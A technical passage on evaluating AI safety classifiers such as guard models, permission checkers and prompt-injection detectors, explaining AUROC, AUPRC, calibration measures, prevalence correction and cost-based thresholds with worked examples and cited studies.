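All of these metrics describe a classifier at one threshold. If the classifier outputs a score, a curve can show how it would perform at every possible threshold. Suppose a checker scores three unsafe actions at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five safe ones at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unsafe actions but also blocks more of the safe ones:

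| Threshold | Recall | False-block rate | Precision | Precision with ten times as many safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 20% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 13% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-block rate. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. The 3 unsafe and 5 safe actions form 15 pairs. The unsafe action scored 0.9 outscores all five safe ones, the one at 0.7 outscores four and the one at 0.4 outscores three, so AUROC is 12/15 = 0.80. Random scores would give 0.5.

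The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The usual estimate of the area under it, called AUPRC or average precision, is the average of the precision values when the threshold is set at each unsafe case's score. In this example, the estimate is (1 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.76.

Now suppose there are ten safe actions at each of the five safe scores instead of one. There are ten times as many pairs, but the unsafe action still scores higher in 80% of them, so AUROC is still 0.80. The ROC curve is also the same, because recall uses only unsafe cases and the false-block rate uses only safe ones. But there are ten times as many false blocks at any given threshold, so precision falls, and AUPRC drops from 0.76 to 0.43.

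Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) warns that the high AUPRC values in its own comparison of prompt-injection detectors partly reflect the test data, which are 88.2% attacks. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.88 on those data.

AUROC can mislead in a different way. It averages over all false-block rates from 0 to 100%, and nobody would run a permission checker that blocked 60% of safe actions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a prompt-injection detector, had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.82 on one test set. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of safe inputs, it caught 0.5% of attacks, no better than flagging 1% of inputs at random. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model used as a judge on the same set, had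 an AUROC of 0.93 and caught about 55% of attacks at that false-block rate. The 0.11 difference in AUROC does not show that ProtectAI v2 is useless at a low false-block rate while Llama-3.1-8B is not.

This happens when a small share of the safe cases get very high scores. These cases barely affect AUROC, because most safe cases still score low. But a strict limit on false blocks forces the threshold above them, and above most of the attacks too. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which studies attacks on a surgical robot, uses AUROC to compare detectors but calls it "not a deployment figure" for this reason. The robot's monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean more than 150 false alarms an hour.

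### Which curve to prefer

Researchers have long disagreed about which curve to use when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for the precision-recall curve. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a classifier caught half of the positives and wrongly flagged 16% of the negatives, which meant 160 false alarms on the smaller set and 1,600 on the larger one. Precision was therefore about 75% on the smaller set and 25% on the larger one, even though the ROC curves were identical.

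Another test used real programs that search for a type of gene. On a set with 111 true genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106, so the choice between the two programs depends on the metric.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that AUPRC is not always a better metric than AUROC when positives are rare. It proves that both metrics depend on an average of the false positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the positive cases. AUROC weights these thresholds equally, while AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of all cases that the classifier flags there. That share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC penalizes high-scoring mistakes more heavily than low-scoring ones.

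In the small example above, a safe action scores just above an unsafe one in two places: 0.8 above 0.7, and 0.5 above 0.4. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. Swapping the higher pair raises AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, while swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter most. If only the top-ranked cases will get an expensive follow-up, as when chemists choose which molecules to test, high-scoring mistakes matter most and AUPRC is appropriate. If misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, the threshold will be low and low-scoring mistakes matter most, so they recommend AUROC. They also recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the classifier.

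When groups differ in prevalence, selecting for AUPRC can favor the group where positives are more common. Under certain conditions, the ranking correction that raises AUPRC most is always in that group. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking within the first group and, in one version, made it worse within the second. The evidence from real data was weaker, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. For a permission checker, selecting for AUPRC could favor improvements on file deletions, say, if they are often unsafe, over improvements on a kind of action that is rarely unsafe.

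Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, object to AUPRC because it depends on both the classifier's quality and the prevalence of positives in the test set. They tried subtracting the score of a random classifier, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence. When only low false positive rates matter, they suggest calculating the area under just that part of the ROC curve, for instance up to a false positive rate of 10%. In their simulations, this partial area distinguished two classifiers that the full AUROC did not, and it did not change with prevalence.

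The older advice to prefer AUPRC over AUROC for imbalanced data is still common. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better for such data, 167 of them without a citation. The recent guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and that the precision-recall curve is often more informative.

The two sides mostly address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that an ROC curve doesn't show how many alarms will be false, but as McDermott and colleagues argue, this doesn't make AUPRC a better way to choose between classifiers. However, their advice to use AUROC when misses are costly suits permission checkers poorly. It assumes that the operator can tolerate the false blocks that come with a low threshold, and when unsafe actions are rare, these far outnumber the correct blocks. ProtectAI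 v2 is an example of what can go wrong. For a checker that blocks actions automatically, recall at a false-block rate that users would accept is more useful than AUROC or AUPRC.

### Carrying results to another prevalence

Recall, the miss rate, the false-block rate, the ROC curve, AUROC and the partial area stay the same when the proportions of safe and unsafe cases change. Precision, accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient combine results from both classes, so a published value holds only at the benchmark's prevalence. An evaluator can recalculate these four for a different prevalence from recall and the false-block rate, as in the table for NEXUS. Recalculating AUPRC requires both rates at every threshold. An evaluator can't do any of this from F1 alone, because many combinations of recall and false-block rate produce the same F1.

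These calculations assume that the proportion of unsafe cases may differ between the benchmark and the deployment, but that the classifier's scores for unsafe cases have the same distribution in both, as do its scores for safe cases. This assumption often fails. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, and that changing only the mix of safe cases moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

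Hossain and colleagues also tested NEXUS on 200 harder plans, written without the vocabulary of its rules. It flagged 16 of the 35 plans it should have allowed, a false-block rate of 46%, compared with 4% on the easier plans. It also flagged 142 of the 165 plans it should have blocked, a recall of 86%. At 1% prevalence, these rates would give a precision of about 2%, instead of 19%.

A benchmark can also overstate how often a monitor will raise false alarms. In PreAct-Bench, each unethical record has an ethical counterpart with the same task, which makes the ethical records unusually easy to mistake for unethical ones. Most of an agent's real work is probably more routine, so a monitor might raise fewer false alarms in deployment.

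The false-block rate is much easier to check on real traffic than recall. If 99% of actions are safe, nearly all of them can be used to measure the false-block rate, and the share of actions that the classifier flags gives a rough upper limit without any labels. At 1% prevalence, NEXUS would flag 4.9% of plans, close to its false-block rate of 4%. To check recall, someone has to find the unsafe actions that the classifier allowed.

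## Checking whether confidence scores can be believed

AUROC and the curves in the previous section use a classifier's scores only to rank cases. Operators often also want to use a score as a probability. For example, they may take a permission checker's score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance that a command is unsafe, and set a threshold or call in a person on that basis. For most guard models that researchers have tested, these probabilities are off by 10 percentage points or more on average.

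### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the commands it scores at 0.9 are unsafe. Most papers instead check its confidence, which is the probability it gives to the label it chose. A command with an unsafe score of 0.1, for example, gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. Calibration then means that the classifier is right in 90% of the decisions it makes with a confidence of 0.9. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5.

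The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the decisions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and two bins:

| Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
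| 800 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ECE | | | | 0.08 |

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Both points here lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident. Some diagrams plot the probability of one class, from 0 to 1, instead of confidence. An overconfident classifier's points then lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because its scores are too extreme at both ends.

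A classifier can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores are useless for deciding which labels to trust. The classifier in the example is right in 82% of cases. If it reported 82% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its right and wrong labels would all have the same score.

The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an unsafe case and 0 for a safe one. With two labels, it equals the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right decision or 0 for a wrong one. In the example, it is 0.132, and it splits into two parts:

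- calibration: 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010
- discrimination: 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.122

The first part is calculated from the gaps in the table. The second shrinks as each bin gets closer to containing only right decisions or only wrong ones. Reporting 82% confidence every time would reduce the first part to zero but raise the second to 0.148, making the total worse. Correcting the two confidences to 90% and 50% would also reduce the first part to zero, but leave the second unchanged.

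The Brier score is never lower than the square of the ECE, so readers can quickly check published figures against each other. Mao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.19 for one of their cart-pole monitors before recalibration. The square of 0.74 is 0.55, so the two figures can't describe the same predictions.

A third measure, log loss, averages the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. It penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. *Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 guard models, including Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard, which have almost the same average ECE (12.7% and 12.6%). But Llama Guard 4's log loss is 1.69 and NemoGuard's is 0.50, so Llama Guard 4 must make some of its mistakes with near certainty.

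### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A guard model writes its label as a token. Before it does so, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the standard way to turn these into a probability, which is to keep only the logits of the label tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters:

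probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Using the label probability as a confidence score requires access to the logits, which some companies don't provide. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, could not calculate ECE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 for this reason. Evaluators can instead ask the model to state its confidence. Hu recorded both the label probability and the stated confidence for six general-purpose models, asking each for a number from 1 to 10 along with its label. For every model, the stated number was closer to the actual accuracy but worse at ranking right decisions above wrong ones. The ranking may be worse partly because a ten-step scale gives many cases the same number.

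*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that writes about 238 tokens per verdict, most of them reasoning before the label, and found that 99.8% of its label probabilities were pinned at zero or one. Such a guard has probably settled on an answer in its reasoning, so the label's probability carries little information about how close the decision was. There are also almost no intermediate values at which to set a threshold. When false blocks were limited to 1% of safe cases, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A smaller guard that gives a score without reasoning first had an ECE of 4.3%.

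### Adjusting the scores

Developers can often improve the scores without retraining the classifier, using labeled cases that it did not see in training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labeled cases. If T is above 1, it pulls all probabilities towards 50%:

| Logit difference | Probability of "unsafe" | Probability with T = 2 |
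|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| −1 | 27% | 38% |

Dividing every logit difference by the same positive T keeps the differences in the same order, and a larger difference always means a higher probability, so the ranking of the cases and the AUROC stay the same. A difference of 0 remains 0, so no case crosses 50% and no label changes at that threshold. Decisions do change at other thresholds. An operator who blocks at 0.8 would block the first two cases before scaling but only the first afterwards, so the operator has to adjust the threshold when the scores change.

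Temperature scaling can't correct a classifier's lean towards one label. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the logit difference by one number and then adds another. For example, a multiplier of 0.5 and a shift of −1.5 change a logit difference of 2 to −0.5, which lowers the probability from 88% to 38%. If the multiplier is positive, the ranking of examples stays the same, but their predicted labels can change.

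Isotonic regression converts scores to probabilities without assuming a formula. It uses the frequencies observed in the labeled cases, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose 30% of the cases scored at 0.6 are unsafe, 20% of those at 0.7 and 50% of those at 0.8, with equally many cases at each score. The cases at 0.7 are unsafe less often than those at 0.6, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 25%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than fitting a formula does, and merged cases can no longer be ranked against each other.

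Mao and colleagues set aside 60,000 samples from their simulated racing car for calibration. They tried seven methods, and isotonic regression worked best. For a monitor that predicts the probability that the car will still be on the track 60 frames later, recalibration cut ECE from 0.072 to 0.008. The monitors for the physical donkey car were harder to calibrate. One that predicts 90 frames ahead still had an ECE of 0.21 after recalibration, down from 0.33.

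### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on seven sets of prompts, four sets of responses and one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also tried three ways to correct the models' confidence scores.

The first was temperature scaling. The second, contextual calibration, needs no labeled data. It gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's bias. It then divides the probabilities for real inputs by this bias and rescales them. Here are the average ECEs in percent:

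| Guard | Prompts | with temperature | with contextual | Responses | with temperature | with contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
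| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Liu and colleagues call an ECE above 10% poor calibration. By that standard, every average in the table indicates poor calibration, before and after correction. The main cause is overconfidence. Most of the guards whose confidence the paper plots made the majority of their decisions with confidence above 90%.

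Temperature scaling helped a little in most cases, by 3.3 points at best, and made MD-Judge worse. This is probably because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. On XSTest, scaling cut Llama Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4%.

Contextual calibration helped most guards on prompts but hurt most of them on responses. It can go wrong by treating a sensible prediction as bias. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, and dividing by this supposed bias turns a prompt scored as 95% safe into one scored as only about 9% safe. On HarmBench, where the requests are harmful, this lowered ECE from 6.3% to 0.1%, but on OpenAI's moderation set, which also contains harmless text, it raised ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

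The third method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabeled cases. On prompts, it raised the average ECE of all six guards tested. Liu and colleagues suspect that it fails when the batch contains many more cases of one class than the other, since the average then reflects the class imbalance as well as the guard's bias.

On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues cite this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still have unreliable confidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of WildGuard's labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels. Unless one of the figures is wrong, at least 21 points of the ECE must therefore come from decisions that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. Low confidence in correct decisions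 is much less dangerous than high confidence in wrong ones, though it would send many correct decisions to a reviewer unnecessarily.

A guard's calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. For HarmBench-Mistral, ECE was 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. In a test that points to one possible cause, Liu and colleagues replaced the responses with a single space, which can't be harmful, and had Llama Guard 3 classify them. Its average probability for "safe" was 63% when the prompt was safe and 16% when the prompt was unsafe, so it was largely classifying the prompt.

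### Safety-Flag: thirteen models on the same items

Hu's Safety-Flag allows a more direct comparison, because every model labels the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. The test covers six general-purpose models, four guard models and three reference models. The general-purpose models and the reference models all get the same instruction: answer (A) to flag the item or (B) not to, and state a confidence. Here are the results for the general-purpose models:

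| Model | False-block rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 26% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32% | 25% |
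| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46% | 33% |

Llama flags almost everything, including 85% of the benign items, while OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items. One item OLMo missed, which contains no slur or swear word, was a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

All six models are overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A temperature of 9 turns a confidence of 99.99% into about 74%. The method did far better here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and measured ECE on the other half, so both halves contained the same kinds of text, which probably explains most of the difference. Deployers can expect results closer to Hu's if they fit the temperature on a labelled sample of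 their own traffic, and closer to those of Liu and colleagues if they borrow one from a public benchmark.

Temperature scaling did nothing for the error rates. Llama still flags 85% of benign items, only with less confidence.

The last column gives the error rate on the items the model still decides alone when a person reviews the half on which it is least confident. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this would equal the rate for all items. Review helps every model, but Qwen2.5-7B's error rate falls from 21% to 8%, while OLMo's falls only from 32% to 25%. OLMo had a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5-7B, so ECE didn't predict which model would benefit more from review. Temperature scaling can't change this column, since it doesn't change the items' order. Na found a larger benefit for the guard that scores directly, whose error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it passed on its least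 confident half.

The four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated on average, with ECEs from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma. However, Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlaps with the test data. WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items, while ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

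These profiles depend on the prompt as well as the model. Hu repeated part of the test with the letters swapped, so that (B) meant "flag". On XSTest, Llama's false-block rate fell from 97% to 33%, which suggests that much of the original rate came from a bias toward answering (A). On a set of everyday moral judgments, the share of immoral actions that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while the share of acceptable actions it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to measure the error rates again, and should refit the temperature too.

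### How ECE can mislead

ECE depends on how the cases are binned. Suppose a classifier makes 500 decisions with 90% confidence and 500 with 70%, and is right 80% of the time in each group. If each group has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in both, so ECE is 0.10. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is zero. Very narrow bins inflate ECE because chance differences count as gaps. In a bin of 20 cases, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% confidence will typically differ from 80% by about 7 points by chance. A good check is to calculate ECE twice, once with bins of equal width and once with bins that hold equal numbers of cases. Hu did this with ten bins, and the results differed by at most 0.003.

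Pooling different kinds of cases can hide errors in the same way. OLMo's pooled ECE of 0.127 is practically tied for the lowest in the table, but its ECE on individual benchmarks ranges from 0.039 on Aegis to 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items.

Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama's was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, while OLMo's was 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on benign ones. These figures show opposite failures that the pooled ECE hides, but they are easy to misread because even a perfectly calibrated classifier does badly on this measure. Suppose it scores 100 commands at 0.7 and 70 of them are unsafe. It labels all 100 unsafe, with 70% confidence. It is right about the 70 unsafe commands, a gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy, and wrong about the 30 safe ones, a gap of 0.70. Llama's 0.73 therefore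 mostly restates its false-block rate, which is easier to interpret. A better way to look for hidden miscalibration is to split the cases by something known before the decision, such as the type of action, the language or the source of the text.

ECEs from different papers are often not comparable, even for the same guard and benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation set, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 28.8% for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5%. The reported F1 scores also differ, at 66% and 79% respectively. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the guard ran in its strict mode, which counts borderline text as unsafe, and this may account for much of the difference.

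### Correcting scores for a different prevalence

A score can be perfectly calibrated in a test and far too high in use, because the right probability depends on how common unsafe cases are. In a test with 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe commands, a checker might give a score of 0.9 to 90 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. Of these 100 commands, 90 are unsafe, so the score is calibrated for this test.

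Now suppose the checker handles 1,000,000 commands, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and scores each class as it did in the test. Again, 90 unsafe commands score 0.9, but so do 9,990 safe ones (1% of 999,000). Only 90 of these 10,080 commands, or about 0.9%, are unsafe.

The general correction uses Bayes' rule with odds again. Like a flag, a score multiplies the prevalence odds by a factor, here how many times more common that score is among unsafe cases than among safe ones. If the scores within each class keep the same distribution, this factor is the same in the test and in use, and dividing one set of odds by the other removes it:

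odds in use = odds in the test × (prevalence odds in use / prevalence odds in the test)

For a score of 0.9 from a balanced test, the odds in the test are 9 to 1 and the prevalence odds are 1 to 1. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe in use, the prevalence odds there are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 9 to 999, which is again a probability of about 0.9%. Here are some other values:

| Calibrated score in a balanced test | If 1% of cases are unsafe | If 0.1% are unsafe |
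|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The guard introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* estimates how much better a text fits the label "unsafe" than the label "safe", then turns this ratio into a probability by explicitly assuming that the two classes are equally common. Anyone who uses it on traffic with a different mix of safe and unsafe texts would need to correct the probability for that mix.

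The correction adds the same number to every logit difference (−6.9 for a prevalence of one in 1,000), so the order of the cases stays the same. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves 50% at 50%, but Platt scaling can learn it from labeled cases with the new prevalence.

The correction depends heavily on the highest scores being accurate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 9% chance that the command is unsafe, and a score of 0.999 to a 50% chance. To tell whether test commands with a given score are unsafe 99% or 99.9% of the time, an evaluator would need about 1,000 of them, of which about ten would be safe in the first case and one in the second. Few benchmarks are that large. The operator also has to know the approximate prevalence in use, and the scores within each class must have the same distribution as in the test.

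### Unfamiliar formats

That last condition often fails when the format of the input changes. Pham and colleagues tested guards on three benchmarks whose formats differ from the usual single prompt or response. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each case comes with a written policy, and the guard has to classify whether the behavior breaks it. Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE between 2% and 9% on eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses, and between 40% and 49% on these three benchmarks. Every public guard in the comparison had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three.

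UniGuard is meant to fix this during training. The researchers took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in several formats, such as a conversation, a single agent's record and a record of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on all the versions. Part of the training penalizes the guard when its confidence in one version differs from the average probability it gives to the correct label in other versions of the same case. The penalty is twice as heavy for overconfidence as for underconfidence.

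The average ECE on the three benchmarks fell from 43% to 8%. A version trained on the new data but without the confidence penalty averaged 30%, so part of the improvement came from the data. When other methods replaced the penalty, the average was 18% with temperature scaling, which uses a single fixed temperature, and 15% with contextual calibration. It was 10% with Thermometer, in which a second model predicts the right temperature. Thermometer therefore came close to the penalty's result without changing how the guard is trained, but a single fixed temperature did not.

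Pham and colleagues also checked whether a confidence threshold carries over to new formats. On familiar data, they chose a threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest on for review. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases, while the version without the penalty decided only 34% to 42%. Pham and colleagues count the lower share as a failure because somebody has to review the remaining cases. It is less clearly a failure for safety, because the version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, for instance 88% against 75% on ATBench. A fair comparison would have both versions decide the same share of cases.

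The opposite failure, confidence that stays high as inputs drift away from the training data, is more dangerous because nothing prompts a review. A second model that predicts whether the guard's label is right offers only limited protection. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models, which can work without access to the guard's probabilities. On 13 datasets that the models had not trained on, the best combination of model and guard had an average ECE of 0.206.

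## Setting the threshold and deciding what to pass on

A calibrated score gives the probability that an action is unsafe. Whether to block the action also depends on the relative harm of allowing an unsafe action and blocking a safe one. Operators can pass doubtful cases to a larger model or a person instead of deciding them immediately.

### The cost-based rule

Suppose an action has probability p of being unsafe. Allowing it does harm only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Blocking it does harm only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false block. Blocking is the cheaper choice when the second number is smaller, which gives this rule:

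block if p ≥ cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. An action with a 1% chance of being unsafe has an expected loss of 2 if allowed and 0.99 if blocked, where a false block counts as 1, so the software should block it even though it is almost certainly safe.

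The rule also applies outside AI safety. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it for security alerts. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers. In that paper's main results, a miss is weighted half as heavily as a false positive, so the threshold is two-thirds.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which is about filtering hostile documents out of the material that a question-answering system retrieves, adds a third price, for passing a case on. If the reviewer is always right, passing a case on is the cheapest option when a review costs less than either of the other two expected costs. That happens when p lies between these limits:

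- lower limit: cost of a review / cost of a miss
- upper limit: 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a false block)

Suppose a false block has a loss of 1, a miss 200 and a review 0.1. The software should then allow actions with a probability of harm below 0.05%, block those above 90% and pass on the rest for review. Because the loss from a review is so low, review replaces most automatic blocks. If a review had the same loss as a false block, no case would be worth passing on.

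### Miscalibrated scores and disputed costs

A threshold as low as 0.5% is very sensitive to calibration. Suppose the right temperature for a guard is 5, which is within the range that Hu found for general-purpose models, but the operator applies the threshold to the raw scores. An action just below the threshold has a logit difference of about −5.3. Dividing by 5 gives −1.06, which corresponds to a 26% probability that the action is unsafe. The software would allow it, even though the expected harm equals that of about 51 false blocks.

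Scores from a balanced test cause the opposite problem. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe in deployment, a true probability of 0.5% corresponds to a score of 83% on the balanced test. An operator who blocked every action scoring 0.5% or higher would stop a huge number of actions not worth stopping.

With labeled cases, an operator can avoid probabilities altogether by trying every threshold and keeping the one with the lowest average cost. This requires only that the scores rank cases well. If a false block costs 1, the average cost per case is:

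(1 − prevalence) × false-block rate + prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss

Hu used this formula to compare models at their default thresholds. When 1% of items are harmful, OLMo has the lowest cost of the general-purpose models at all three cost ratios tested (1, 5 and 10), even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. When half of the items are harmful and the cost of a miss is 10, Gemma has the lowest cost.

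The comparison leaves out the option of having no classifier. At 1% prevalence, if a miss counts as 10 false blocks, allowing everything gives an expected loss of 0.10 per item, compared with 0.15 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B does better than no classifier only when a miss counts as more than about 20 false blocks. A higher threshold would lower that figure. Ordinary traffic would also lower it, because some of Hu's benign items were designed to look harmful.

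No experiment can settle how to weigh a miss against a false alarm. A user whose work keeps stopping because of false alarms and a colleague whose files disappeared after a miss will give different answers. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* treats the ratio between the two as a question of governance and shows results for ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20. The kidney study chose its range of ratios, from 0.1 to 9, before the analysis, so the results couldn't influence the choice. If the same threshold does well across the whole disputed range, the disagreement doesn't matter in practice.

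It also helps to work out how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false block, for a given threshold to be right. For calibrated scores, the usual default of 50% implies that the two are equally bad.

Weights on error rates need care because each rate is a share of its own class. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their thresholds were chosen to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-block rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. Ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, these weights imply that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false block, even though the weight on the false-block rate is ten times as large.

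### Recall at a fixed false-block rate

Operators who can't quantify the harm of a miss often know how many false blocks their users will tolerate. They can fix the false-block rate at, say, 1% and measure recall at that rate. The evaluator sorts the scores of the safe cases and sets the threshold so that only the top 1% are at or above it. Recall is the share of unsafe cases at or above that threshold. With 1,000 safe cases, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

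Limiting how often a classifier wrongly flags safe texts can reverse a comparison based on accuracy. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as a guard and tested it with and without written reasoning before the label. Reasoning generally improved accuracy in the study. With reasoning, this model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at the default threshold but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they limited wrong flags to 1% of safe texts, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

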